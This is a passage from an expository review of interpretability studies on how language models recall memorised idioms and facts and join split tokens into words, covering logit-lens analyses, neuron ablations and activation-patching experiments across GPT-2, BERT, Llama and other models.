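### Telling memorised idioms apart

To check that the curves distinguish the two sets of idioms, the researchers trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict from the curves whether a model had memorised an idiom. They balanced the test sets, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for several kinds of input.

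| Input to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 77.6 |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| Both | 83.6 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Token identities | 58.0 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 71.6 |

In GPT-2 large, the probability at the last layer alone does almost as well as the probabilities at all 36 layers. The gap of 0.7 points is smaller than the reported variation between test splits (2.3 points). The earlier layers add more in GPT-2 medium (about 5 points) and BERT base (about 6.5 points).

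High accuracy from the last layer is not surprising, because "memorised" here means that the model's answer was correct, and a reasonably well-calibrated model gives its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. The classifier would probably also succeed on many tasks that don't involve memory.

The ranks matter more for the claim about early layers, because candidate promotion describes a change in rank. If a steep early fall in rank were characteristic of recall, the ranks should separate memorised idioms from the others. In GPT-2 large, the ranks separate them no better than token identities do, and in BERT large they do worse. Adding the ranks to the probabilities lowers accuracy in all four models. Haviv and colleagues suspect that the ranks carry little meaningful information, although they say so mainly about the upper layers, where most ranks are 0.

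Newer models show a similarly weak link between correctness and settling early. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models, including Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, to measure the layer at which each settled on its answer. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. This suggests that correct and incorrect predictions usually change in similar ways from layer to layer. The test used questions rather than idioms, so it isn't direct evidence about recall.

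### Removing feed-forward neurons

Curves show only what a lens reads, so the researchers also intervened in GPT-2 medium. They took a random sample of 100 idioms the model had memorised and switched off neurons in its feed-forward layers, which have 4,096 neurons each. They measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the length of its output vector, and called the ten largest contributions in a layer dominant. They set those ten to zero in one experiment and the remaining 4,086 to zero in the other. They repeated both experiments for every single layer and every run of two or three neighbouring layers, and counted how often the predicted token changed.

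| Where they removed the non-dominant neurons | Effect on the right word |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | loses first place for all 100 idioms; average rank worse than 6,000 |
| Layers 2–4 | average rank drops from 0 to about 60 |
| Layers 11–24, up to three at a time | almost always keeps first place, with a lower probability |

The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers and more gently afterwards. Removing three middle or upper layers reduced the probability of the right word by up to 33%, but the word usually still ranked first. Haviv and colleagues interpret this as confirmation of the two phases, in which the lower layers choose the word and the upper layers raise its probability.

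The second experiment was more drastic than the label "non-dominant" suggests, because zeroing all but ten neurons removes 99.8% of a feed-forward layer and comes close to deleting it. That might impair any prediction, especially when the layer is the first, which has the largest share of the bigram weights. The researchers ran this test only on memorised idioms. Without the same test on Wikipedia prompts or other confident predictions, the results can't show that the first layer matters more for recall than for other predictions.

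The decline with depth could also arise because an error in layer 1 passes through 23 more layers, each of which receives an input unlike anything in training, while an error in layer 22 passes through only two. The measure also makes late damage harder to see, because the right word usually has a large lead by then and the count changes only when another word overtakes it. Early layers would therefore look somewhat more important even if every layer contributed equally to recall.

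The experiment still shows that GPT-2 medium rarely needs any particular three neighbouring feed-forward layers in its upper half to select "ear", because removing them rarely changed the prediction. The model may already have the information it needs before layer 11, or the later layers may hold it in so many places that losing three of them makes little difference. Attention heads in the upper layers could also retrieve the word, since the experiment left all attention intact.

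The result for layers 2 to 4 is hard to explain if the phrase is simply stored there. With almost all of their feed-forward neurons removed, the right word still had an average rank of about 60 in a vocabulary of 50,257. If these layers held the only record of the phrase, one would expect a rank in the thousands, as after the loss of layer 1. The phrase may be stored redundantly, or mostly elsewhere, or in the ten neurons that this test leaves active.

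Removing only those ten neurons in the first layer, about a quarter of one per cent of the layer, also pushed the right word below rank 6,000. Removing the dominant neurons of other layers had no comparable effect. If the same ten neurons dominate the first layer whatever the text, they probably do something general, such as preparing the vector for later layers. If different neurons dominate for different idioms, some of them may respond to particular phrases. Repeating the ablation with the ten neurons that dominate for another idiom would help to distinguish these cases.

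### Memorised facts

The researchers then repeated the lens analysis on facts, using GPT-2 medium and LAMA-UHN, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements that leaves out easily guessed ones. They kept statements with the blank at the end and one listed answer, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is". The model completed 786 of the 17,855 statements correctly. The curves for these resembled the ones for memorised idioms. The answer reached a low rank at layer 16, and its probability then rose quickly.

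Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, applied the logit lens to prompts such as "The capital of France is". In the smallest GPT-2, attention heads first bring the country's name to the last position, where the lens shows "France" ahead of "Paris". The next feed-forward layer then shifts the vector away from the country and towards its capital. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the capital overtakes the country at layer 15, about two thirds of the way through the model and so not early. Lv and colleagues number layers from 0, so this is the same layer that Haviv and colleagues call 16.

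The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different prompts and LAMA-UHN covers 22 kinds of relation. For capitals, though, the model seems to derive the right answer from the country at the layer where that answer becomes the top prediction. That is hard to reconcile with early layers having already retrieved it. Gupta and colleagues likewise include recalling facts among the tasks for which models use their later layers.

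The facts also differed from the idioms in the last two layers, where the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which usually allow several continuations even when the dataset lists only one. They examined 100 prompts by hand, and for 82 of them the model's top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

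Lv and colleagues observed such a fall in several models, at times also in the last two layers, and attribute it to two steps in the final layer. Most attention heads there attend to the first token of the text and push the prediction towards very common tokens such as "and" or "a". The feed-forward layer then moves the vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted by frequency. When they counteracted the feed-forward step in the smallest GPT-2, the probability of the correct capital rose from 15.5% to 25.9% (the main text gives the starting value as 5.5%). They interpret the two steps as protection against confident mistakes, which are heavily penalised in training.

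For direct evidence on GPT-2 medium, they estimated the part of the last feed-forward layer's output that stays the same across prompts. In the plane defined by the capital and the average token, this part points almost exactly from the capital to the average token (cosine similarity 0.976, where 1 means the same direction). They call their account of this layer anecdotal because they could test it only on GPT-2 models.

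The mechanism alone can't explain why the facts lose so much probability while the idioms stay above 0.6, but the two explanations together might. Lv and colleagues found a smaller decline when the prompt began with example sentences about other capitals, which showed that a city should follow. Without these examples, the model tended to prefer safe continuations such as "not". The last layer may reduce the probability of a confident answer most when the prompt allows other continuations, and a good idiom prompt allows very few.

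A plot of ranks alone would not have shown the fall if the right answer had stayed in first place. Lv and colleagues make this point about an earlier study that used rank and described the last layers as a phase in which the answer simply stays first.

### Confident predictions that need no recall

The model predicts the endings of memorised idioms more confidently than those of either comparison set, with a final probability about three times as high. To reach a high final probability, a token has to become much more probable than the alternatives at some point, so a steeper second phase would follow whether or not the confidence came from memorisation. To separate the effects of memorisation and confidence, an experiment needs equally confident predictions that don't depend on a memorised phrase.

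Copying from the prompt is the obvious source of such predictions, because induction heads can continue a repeated sequence that the model never saw in training. A fair comparison would match these cases to the idioms by final probability, word frequency and part of speech, and run both the lens and the ablations on them. If copied words showed the same early fall in rank, candidate promotion would be weak evidence of memory. If their rank fell much later, or if the model still predicted them without the early feed-forward layers that idioms depend on, the case for early recall would be much stronger.

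One existing example points in the second direction, though a single word in a single text is very weak evidence. In the text that nostalgebraist gave GPT-2, the copied word "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, whereas memorised idioms in GPT-2 large do so by about layer 20 of 36.

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also compared memorised tokens with repeated ones, but looked for an internal signal that marks memorisation. One component of the vector after layer 13 had low values for almost all memorised tokens. It also had low values for tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text, and across tokens in general it correlated at almost −0.7 with the probability of the top prediction. Its values for memorised and repeated tokens had distinct distributions, but much of the apparent signal of memorisation reflected the model's certainty.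 The rank and probability curves could also reflect certainty rather than memorisation.

The second phase doesn't seem to be specific to recall. *HyperLens* (2026) measured confidence by passing middle-layer vectors through a few extra transformer layers before decoding them. In Llama 3 8B and three other recent models, confidence rose steadily through the deeper layers on programming problems and logic puzzles. The layer where the rise began depended on the model but varied little between datasets. Models have memorised some code, but a logic puzzle is very different from a fixed phrase. If the model determines where the rise begins, we can't tell from that point in the idiom curves when the model retrieved the idiom.

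### Partial replications on newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. Researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer models, but apparently not all of it. Kim and colleagues reused the completion test and adapted the filters. Four models with at least 32 billion parameters completed between 67% and 80% of the English idioms. These rates can't be compared with GPT-2's 45% and 48% because the scoring rule was looser. For two of the models, the right token only had to be among the top five, and the other two had five attempts at each idiom. Kim and colleagues also examined only the models' answers, not their layers.

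Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, come closer to the original design. They compared memorised with unmemorised text in six families of models with public training data, including Pythia and OLMo. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly, and as unmemorised if it got none of the 32 right. Using the logit lens, they describe a general decoding process for both kinds of text, with some features specific to memorised passages.

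They also ran a disturbance test that, unlike the idiom ablations, compared memorised text with other text. They added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer and compared each later layer with its state in an undisturbed run. The noise disrupted the early layers, but the two runs then became more alike, so the models removed some of the noise. They removed less of it when the text was memorised. Early damage therefore affects recall more than ordinary prediction in these models, as one would expect if recall depended especially on early layers. However, the noise travels through the whole network, so a fragile step at any layer could produce the same result. The memorised passages were also very different from idioms. In Pythia 1B, 75% of them were code or other strictly structured text.

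In a third study, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or copy "London" from the prompt. They used the logit lens to compare the log-probabilities of the two answers at each layer, averaged over 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, including GPT-2 and Pythia, a decisive gap between them appeared only in the second half of the network.

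Fouilhé and colleagues found no clear lead for the remembered answer, "Warsaw", in the first half of the layers. This counts against early recall for capitals, because "Warsaw" should have led there if early layers had retrieved it and the prompt had supplied "London" much later. However, their prompts create a conflict that "play it by" doesn't have, since the false statement also mentions Poland and may interfere with recall from the start. Capitals are also facts, and facts in the idiom study became the top prediction later than idioms did. The raw logit lens, which fails on some models, could also have missed an early preference for "Warsaw".

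## How early layers join several tokens into one representation

The idiom experiments stop at "by", before the model has read the last word, "ear". At that word, the model has to represent the whole idiom, just as it has to represent one person at "Wales" and one compass direction at the last piece of "northeastern". This joining of tokens is called detokenization. It is easiest to study when the model also has a ready-made vector for the whole, because researchers can compare the joined representation with that vector. They can make this comparison only for single words, so the evidence about names and phrases is less direct.

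### Why the vectors can't simply add up

The simplest way to join tokens would be to add or average their vectors. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same vector. Attention avoids this problem because it multiplies the vector of the earlier word by a learned matrix *M*. If a head at "hole" attends fully to "black", the result is

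*h*(black hole) = *e*(hole) + *M* *e*(black)

where *e* is a word's embedding. Swapping the words now changes the sum. But "black" still adds the same vector to "hole" as it would to "coffee", so the difference between "black hole" and "small hole" equals the difference between "black coffee" and "small coffee". Nothing in the sum stands for an astronomical object, so recognition, like completion, needs a later nonlinear step that responds to the combination.

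### Neurons that respond to several tokens

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. That study found neurons in early layers that responded to words split into several tokens, such as "Libertarian", which reached the model as "Libert" and "arian". According to Feucht and colleagues, other neurons responded to the last tokens of compound words, famous people's names and commands in the typesetting language LaTeX. The model's stored phrases would be easy to find if each had its own neuron.

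In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, classifiers that can read only a small number of a layer's neurons, which can help show whether a single neuron is specific to a phrase. They found that the early layers represented compounds such as "social security" through combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases.

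Neurons like these can still identify a phrase together. If three neurons each respond to one phrase in a hundred, independently of one another, all three respond to only one phrase in a million. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer distinguish far more phrases than it has neurons, though phrases that share neurons interfere with each other somewhat. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the weights that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses superposition much more than the rest. Removing individual neurons is therefore an imprecise way to look for a stored phrase, since each removal would also slightly impair recognition of many other phrases.

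### Which earlier tokens attention selects

Before any neuron can respond to "social security", attention has to carry "social" to the position of "security". Kamoda and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 selects the earlier token, and they did so without running the model. The input to the first layer consists only of a token embedding *e* and a position vector *p*, so the weights alone determine how strongly a head at position *i* attends to position *j*:

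score = *x*ᵢ *W* *x*ⱼᵀ + *b* *x*ⱼᵀ, with *x* = (*e* + *p*) / σ

Here *W* and *b* combine the head's learned weights, and σ is the rescaling factor. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term *e*ᵢ *W* *e*ⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) measures how well two tokens match regardless of their positions, except that position slightly affects σ.

For a given current token, the researchers calculated this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 (of 12, counting from 0) gave its two highest scores to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head matched "Korea" most strongly with "North" and "Einstein" with "Albert". For "Jackson", it favoured first names such as "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse".

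A test that went beyond selected examples compared the heads' scores with how often word pairs occur in a large web corpus. It measured ranking quality with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 averaged 0.88 and two other heads about 0.8, while four heads were below 0.5. Only some heads therefore seem suited to joining tokens. Head 1, for example, mainly matches a token with earlier copies of itself.

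Two of the other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. Another term depends only on the identity of the earlier token, and in head 7 it favours rare ones (its correlation with token frequency is −0.68). At "Wales", this term would favour "Princess" over "of".

Some frequent pairs, such as "twentieth century", are not units, because their meaning follows from their parts. The scores also measure only where a head would attend, not whether later layers use the information it retrieves. Kamoda and colleagues add that a model should join tokens selectively, because a word that is already complete doesn't need the token before it. They don't establish how the model switches the process off.

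### Whole words at the last piece

Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on split words showed that in Llama 2 7B the vector at "ts" comes to resemble the embedding of "cats". They also checked whether the model distinguishes real words from other sequences of pieces. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A classifier labelled each vector according to the four most similar vectors in its training set. At the last token it was right 89% of the time at layer 13, but at the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, even though the pieces up to that point also occur together in real words. The signal it detects therefore seems to depend on the word being complete.

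Words that normally take several tokens have no single embedding to compare against, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them with a Patchscope. They inserted the vector from the word's last token into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and counted how often the model wrote out the original word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 succeeded in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not have stored those words as units, or may have stored them in a form that the prompt can't recover.

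They also tested the role of the feed-forward layers. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed the feed-forward outputs at "ing" that pointed to the whole word when read through the logit lens. This affected only about 5% of the layers, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs made almost no difference. Some of the fall was to be expected, because they used the same lens to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them.

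A second test avoids this problem by looking at the model's answers. Llama 2 7B correctly completed 95% of prompts about capitals when the country's name was unsplit and 88% when the researchers split it. Accuracy was 74% when they removed random outputs and 41% when they removed outputs that pointed to the country. The model evidently uses these outputs to identify the country in the prompt. A control that removed other outputs of the same size would make the case stronger, since outputs that point clearly to a word may also be unusually large.

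In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues gave the model new vocabulary entries for words that it normally reads in pieces. They built one set from the joined vectors and another from the average of the pieces' embeddings, then trained a small adjustment while keeping the rest of the model fixed. On Arabic Wikipedia, the original model predicted 53.5% of tokens correctly, compared with 53.2% with the joined vectors and 21.1% with the averages. The gap between the two sets was smaller on English Wikipedia (51.9% against 47.3%). The joined vectors contain information that the model can use and that the averages lack.

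### Measuring success with paired words

The experiments so far don't separate the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, designed pairs of words to do this. They began with 8,933 words that the Llama 2 7B tokenizer keeps whole, and split them artificially. "Poor", for example, became "po" and "or", written po|or below. As a measure of how well the model rejoins the pieces, they used the cosine similarity of two vectors near the end of the network:

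canonicity = cos(*h*₃₀ at the last piece, *h*₃₀ at the unsplit word)

Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so layer 30 is the second-to-last of 32. They avoid the last layer because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

Canonicity is a good predictor of whether the model treats a split word like the unsplit one. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction was the same as after the unsplit word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The results don't follow the boundaries a linguist would choose. When "advanced" is split as ad|vanced, the model continues much as it does after the whole word. When it is split as advance|d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

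Each pair contains one split that succeeds and one that fails, with a difference in canonicity of at least 0.30:

| What the two words share | Successful split | Failed split | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last piece | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First piece | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

The words po|or and err|or end in the same token, so any difference at that position must come from information that attention moves there from the first token. The difference between fo|lder and fo|od must start with the last token itself, because their first token is the same.

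The researchers then patch activations from the run on po|or into the run on err|or, at the last piece. They measure how similar the vector at layer 30 has become to the one for "poor", the word that the second run never contained:

gap closed = (patched run − failed run) / (successful run − failed run)

Without patching, the similarity to "poor" is about 0.43 for runs like the one on err|or and 0.95 for runs like the one on po|or. A patch that closes 53% of this gap raises the similarity from 0.43 to about 0.71.

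### Two steps at layer 1

Patching the attention output at layer 1, the model's second layer, closes 53% of the gap between err|or and po|or, more than patching any other single component at any layer. Patching before layer 1 has no effect. Among feed-forward outputs, the one at layer 2 has the largest effect in these pairs, at 28%.

For fo|lder and fo|od the result is almost the reverse. Patching the layer 1 attention output closes only 1% of the gap, and patching the layer 1 feed-forward output closes 53%. Because "lder" and "od" might attend to "fo" to different degrees, Busigin and Pinter compared the attention outputs directly. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 within a pair, against 0.74 for words with different first pieces, so attention passes on nearly the same information about "fo" in both runs.

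The paper concludes that attention sends information about the first piece, and that the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece. The evidence for the first step is very good, but the evidence for the second is incomplete. The feed-forward output for "lder" would differ from the output for "od" even if the layer ignored "fo" completely, and later layers could then do the combining. Replacing the output with one from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, which rules out a general effect of patching but not this possibility. A better control would use the output from another word that ends in "lder", such as "shoulder". If the patched run still moved towards "folder", the layer 1 output would mainly carry the last piece, and the joining would happen elsewhere.

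Removing the layer 1 feed-forward output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 0 output lowered it by a similar amount. Removing any single output beyond layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. The two early layers matter most, but 0.78 is still far above the score of a typical failed split, so the rest of the network can still join the pieces fairly well when either layer's output is removed. Busigin and Pinter also scaled the layer 1 output up and down, which bears on whether the layer looks words up.

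The patches change the model's predictions as well as its internal vectors. After a failed split, the model's top prediction matched its top prediction for the intended word in 3.5% of cases. The attention patch raised this to 27.6%, while the same patch from an unrelated word raised it to only 3.9%. The rate for successful splits was 60.4%.

### Three attention heads

Three heads at layer 1 account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, more than the two effects combined, so the heads seem to work jointly.

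Patching also shows that the runs differ mainly in the information the heads collect from the first piece. Replacing the value vectors, which carry this information, produces nearly the whole effect, while replacing the attention pattern has a negligible effect. The heads attend to the first piece to a similar degree in both runs, but they collect "po" in one and "err" in the other.

The output of the three heads at the last piece has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, slightly above the −0.01 of the other heads. Still, the further this output shifts the representation towards the whole word, the more likely the split is to succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52). Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a nudge, and the feed-forward layer still has to turn it into a representation of the word.

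### Relays through the middle of a word

For longer words, the experiment uses pairs such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion, which differ only in the first piece. The researchers patch the whole vector at the last piece, layer by layer, until the patch closes 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, the patch reaches 80% at layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three or four, and layer 6 for six. The layer also depends on how far the differing piece is from the last one. If only the middle piece of three differs, the patch reaches 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

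Reaching 80% at layer 2 means that the vector contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word, not that the model has already finished it. This explains why Kaplan and colleagues, who looked for a finished word in the same model, reliably found one only from about layer 8.

To find out how information about the first piece reaches the last, Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at the middle pieces in the successful run with those from the failed run. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so their vectors can differ only in what they have picked up from the first piece. Canonicity at the end fell by up to 9% for words of three pieces and 21% for words of five. These falls are larger than they look, because even the wrong word usually has a fairly high cosine similarity. The middle pieces therefore pass on information about the first piece, although the last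 piece can also attend to the first directly.

Each relay was active for two or three layers, about one layer later than the relay to its left. Disrupting all the middle pieces of a five-piece word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from disrupting each one separately. The relays partly compensate for one another, so an experiment that disrupts one token at a time would underestimate their effect. If phrases work the same way, "of" may carry some information about "Princess" to "Wales".

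### Depth depends on how a model represents position

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main experiments on twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention brought in the earlier pieces and feed-forward layers acted on them, but the number of layers this took varied widely. These differences correspond to how each model represents token order. Models with learned absolute positions add a separate trained vector for each position. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to that distance.

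The table shows the first layer at which patching the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Model | Total layers | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotary | GPT-J 6B | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| rotary | Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| rotary | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| rotary | Pythia 410M | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| rotary | Pythia 1B | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
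| rotary | Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| learned | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| learned | GPT-2 Large | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| learned | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| learned | OPT 1.3B | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| learned | OPT 6.7B | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Joining several tokens into one representation reportedly takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position embeddings and 5 to 10 in models with learned position embeddings. The three Pythia models need the same number of layers for this, although one has 16 in total and another has 32. In this family, the number of layers needed does not grow with the model's depth.

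No other property that Busigin and Pinter compared separates the two groups. GPT-J needs 1 layer and GPT-Neo needs 5, although they use the same training data and tokenizer. However, they also differ in size, and no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a rotary model can pick out the preceding token immediately, whereas a model with learned positions first has to work out which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation.

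Kamoda and colleagues found from the weights of the smallest GPT-2 that its first layer already favours nearby tokens and, among those, tokens likely to go with the current one. Yet in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the last piece after layer 1 closes just 2.3% of the gap, compared with 60.5% in Llama 2 7B. The smallest GPT-2 was not among the twelve models tested, and it may join tokens sooner than the larger versions. If it doesn't, either its first-layer heads retrieve little of what later layers use, or a general preference for nearby tokens is not precise enough to join the right ones.

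The idiom study used GPT-2, so these depths also affect how to interpret its results. To predict "ear", the model has to collect "play" and "it" at "by" through the same kind of attention. GPT-2 Large needs 13 to 15 layers to do this for words of three or four pieces, and memorised endings reached the top of its ranking by about layer 20. Many of those layers may therefore go into gathering the phrase, with the recall itself taking only a few. Repeating the idiom experiment on a rotary model such as Pythia would be a good test of this. If gathering causes the delay, the endings should reach the top several layers earlier.

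### Predicting whether a split will succeed

If the early layers largely determine the outcome, it should be possible to predict the outcome from their vectors. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors in Llama 2 7B for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and for the fifth with the lowest. They then scored new words by how far their vectors lay in the direction from the low-canonicity average to the high-canonicity one. The AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences, and it fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the labels. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

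Leaving out the middle 60% of splits made the task easier, so the probe would do worse on typical words. The probe may also rely partly on the last piece alone, since a single letter such as "d" is probably harder to join than "vanced". But its accuracy rises over the first few layers, which the last piece alone wouldn't easily explain.

### From split words to names and phrases

All of these patching experiments used words that have a token of their own. Llama 2 7B learned a vector for "poor" during training, so when the word is artificially split, the model only has to recover that vector. "Princess of Wales" has no such vector, but it appeared many times in the training data, split into the same tokens the model now receives, while po|or appeared rarely if ever. The model may therefore process familiar phrases differently, perhaps more directly. Busigin and Pinter regard even ordinary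 multi-token words as an open question, so extending their results to phrases is an inference.

One of their controls tested whether layer 1 attention matters as much when two words need no joining, as in "the cat" and "a cat". These pairs have no single-token form, so the researchers measured how closely the patched run resembled the other run at layer 30. The attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words. The same measure could be used to test fixed phrases, with "black hole" and "rabbit hole" as the pair. A result near 50% would suggest that the model joins fixed phrases as it joins split words, and a result near 6% would suggest that it treats them like any two neighbouring words.

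Other studies did include real names and compounds, but their methods show less about causes. Gurnee and colleagues found combinations of neurons for compounds such as "social security", and Kamoda and colleagues found first-layer attention weights suited to names such as "North Korea". The Patchscope descriptions of Diana at "Wales" show that the model has joined the name, but not which components joined it.

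Feucht and colleagues ran the largest test on names and discovered an effect they call token erasure. For each layer of Llama 2 7B, they trained linear probes that use a single vector to identify the current token, its neighbours and tokens slightly further back. They applied the probes to 5,063 prompts that the model completed correctly, about subjects such as "Star Wars". Over the early layers, the probes at "Wars" quickly lost the ability to identify "Wars" itself and the preceding "Star". Probes at other tokens showed no such sudden loss. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the preceding token almost perfectly.

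The researchers also found the effect at the last tokens of 36,723 names and 80,606 words split into several tokens in Wikipedia articles, and they saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B. They interpret it as a sign of the joining process, in which a representation of the film series replaces the separate tokens. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention weights that fit this interpretation for words. The last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and then the weight falls by up to 90%.

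When a linear probe fails, the model may have moved the information into a form the probe can't read rather than erased it. Feucht and colleagues checked that names were not unusually rare in the probes' training data, but they didn't intervene in the model, and they tested only names the model had learned. If erasure reflects stored names, it should be weaker for invented names that look just as plausible, such as those of fictional towns.

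They then used erasure to search for other units in ordinary text. For a sequence of *n* tokens ending at position *q*, their score is

ψ = (δ(*q*, 0) + Σ ± δ(*t*, *i*)) / (1 + 2*n*)

Here δ(*t*, *i*) is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position *t* assigns to the actual token *i* places away. The sum covers every position in the sequence and the two tokens before each. A fall raises the score if the token is inside the sequence and lowers it if the token is outside. For example, if the probability of "Cal" falls at the position of "ary" in "Cal", "g", "ary", the score rises for the whole word "Calgary" and drops for the fragment "g", "ary".

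When applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences in Llama 2 7B, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". Split words and names made up 44.9% of these sequences, but the method found less than 2% of all the split words and names in the articles. In Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, it found roughly 900 sequences, and only 5% were split words or names. Many of the rest were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income".

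These expressions are common, but their meanings follow from their words, so erasure may mark familiar sequences in general, not only those that a model has to store as units. Idioms such as "break a leg" would help distinguish these two possibilities, but Feucht and colleagues don't report separate probe results for idioms.

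## How early layers supply an idiom's figurative meaning

"Kick the bucket" is a stricter test of recognition than a name or a split word. "Princess" and "Wales" both give information about the person they name together, but neither "kick" nor "bucket" is related to death. A model that interprets the phrase as "die" must have learned that meaning for the phrase as a whole.

Some idioms test recall less strictly because their words contribute to the meaning. Someone who had never heard of "looking for a needle in a haystack" could still work out that the search is nearly hopeless. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models combine memory with context and reasoning, especially for idioms of this kind.

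Early evidence that transformers treat idioms as units came from research on translation. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, compared figurative and literal uses of the same expressions and found that the idiom's tokens attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence in figurative uses. Attention weights alone can't show which components supply the figurative meaning, but two studies from 2025 tested this by intervening in the model.

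### Scoring the two readings

In *Tug-of-war between idiom's figurative and literal meanings in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers (numbered from 0). They placed each of 245 idioms in a sentence that stops just before a reason, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The model should continue with a word like "old" or "sick" if it interprets the idiom figuratively, and "angry" or "mad" if it interprets it literally.

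Many words fit each reading, so the researchers built two sets of 20 tokens for every idiom. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They then subtracted the logits that the larger model gave each token *v* after the two paraphrases:

Δ*z*ᵥ = *z*ᵥ(figurative) − *z*ᵥ(literal)

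The 20 tokens with the highest values form the figurative set, and the 20 with the lowest form the literal set. For any sentence *s*, the scores are the total probabilities that the small model gives each set:

*F*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *s*) over the figurative set

*L*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *s*) over the literal set

Some of the sets are noisy. For "let him off the hook", the literal paraphrase is about fishing tackle, but the literal set includes "convicted", "criminal" and "thief".

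The researchers kept only the 110 of the 245 idioms for which *F* was higher than *L* in the original sentence and each paraphrase favoured its own set. Because *F* starts out higher than *L* in the small model for all of these idioms, any damage that blurs the model's predictions will tend to lower *F*. A fall in *F* is therefore more informative if *L* rises, or if the same damage has little effect on other sentences.

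### Removing early layers

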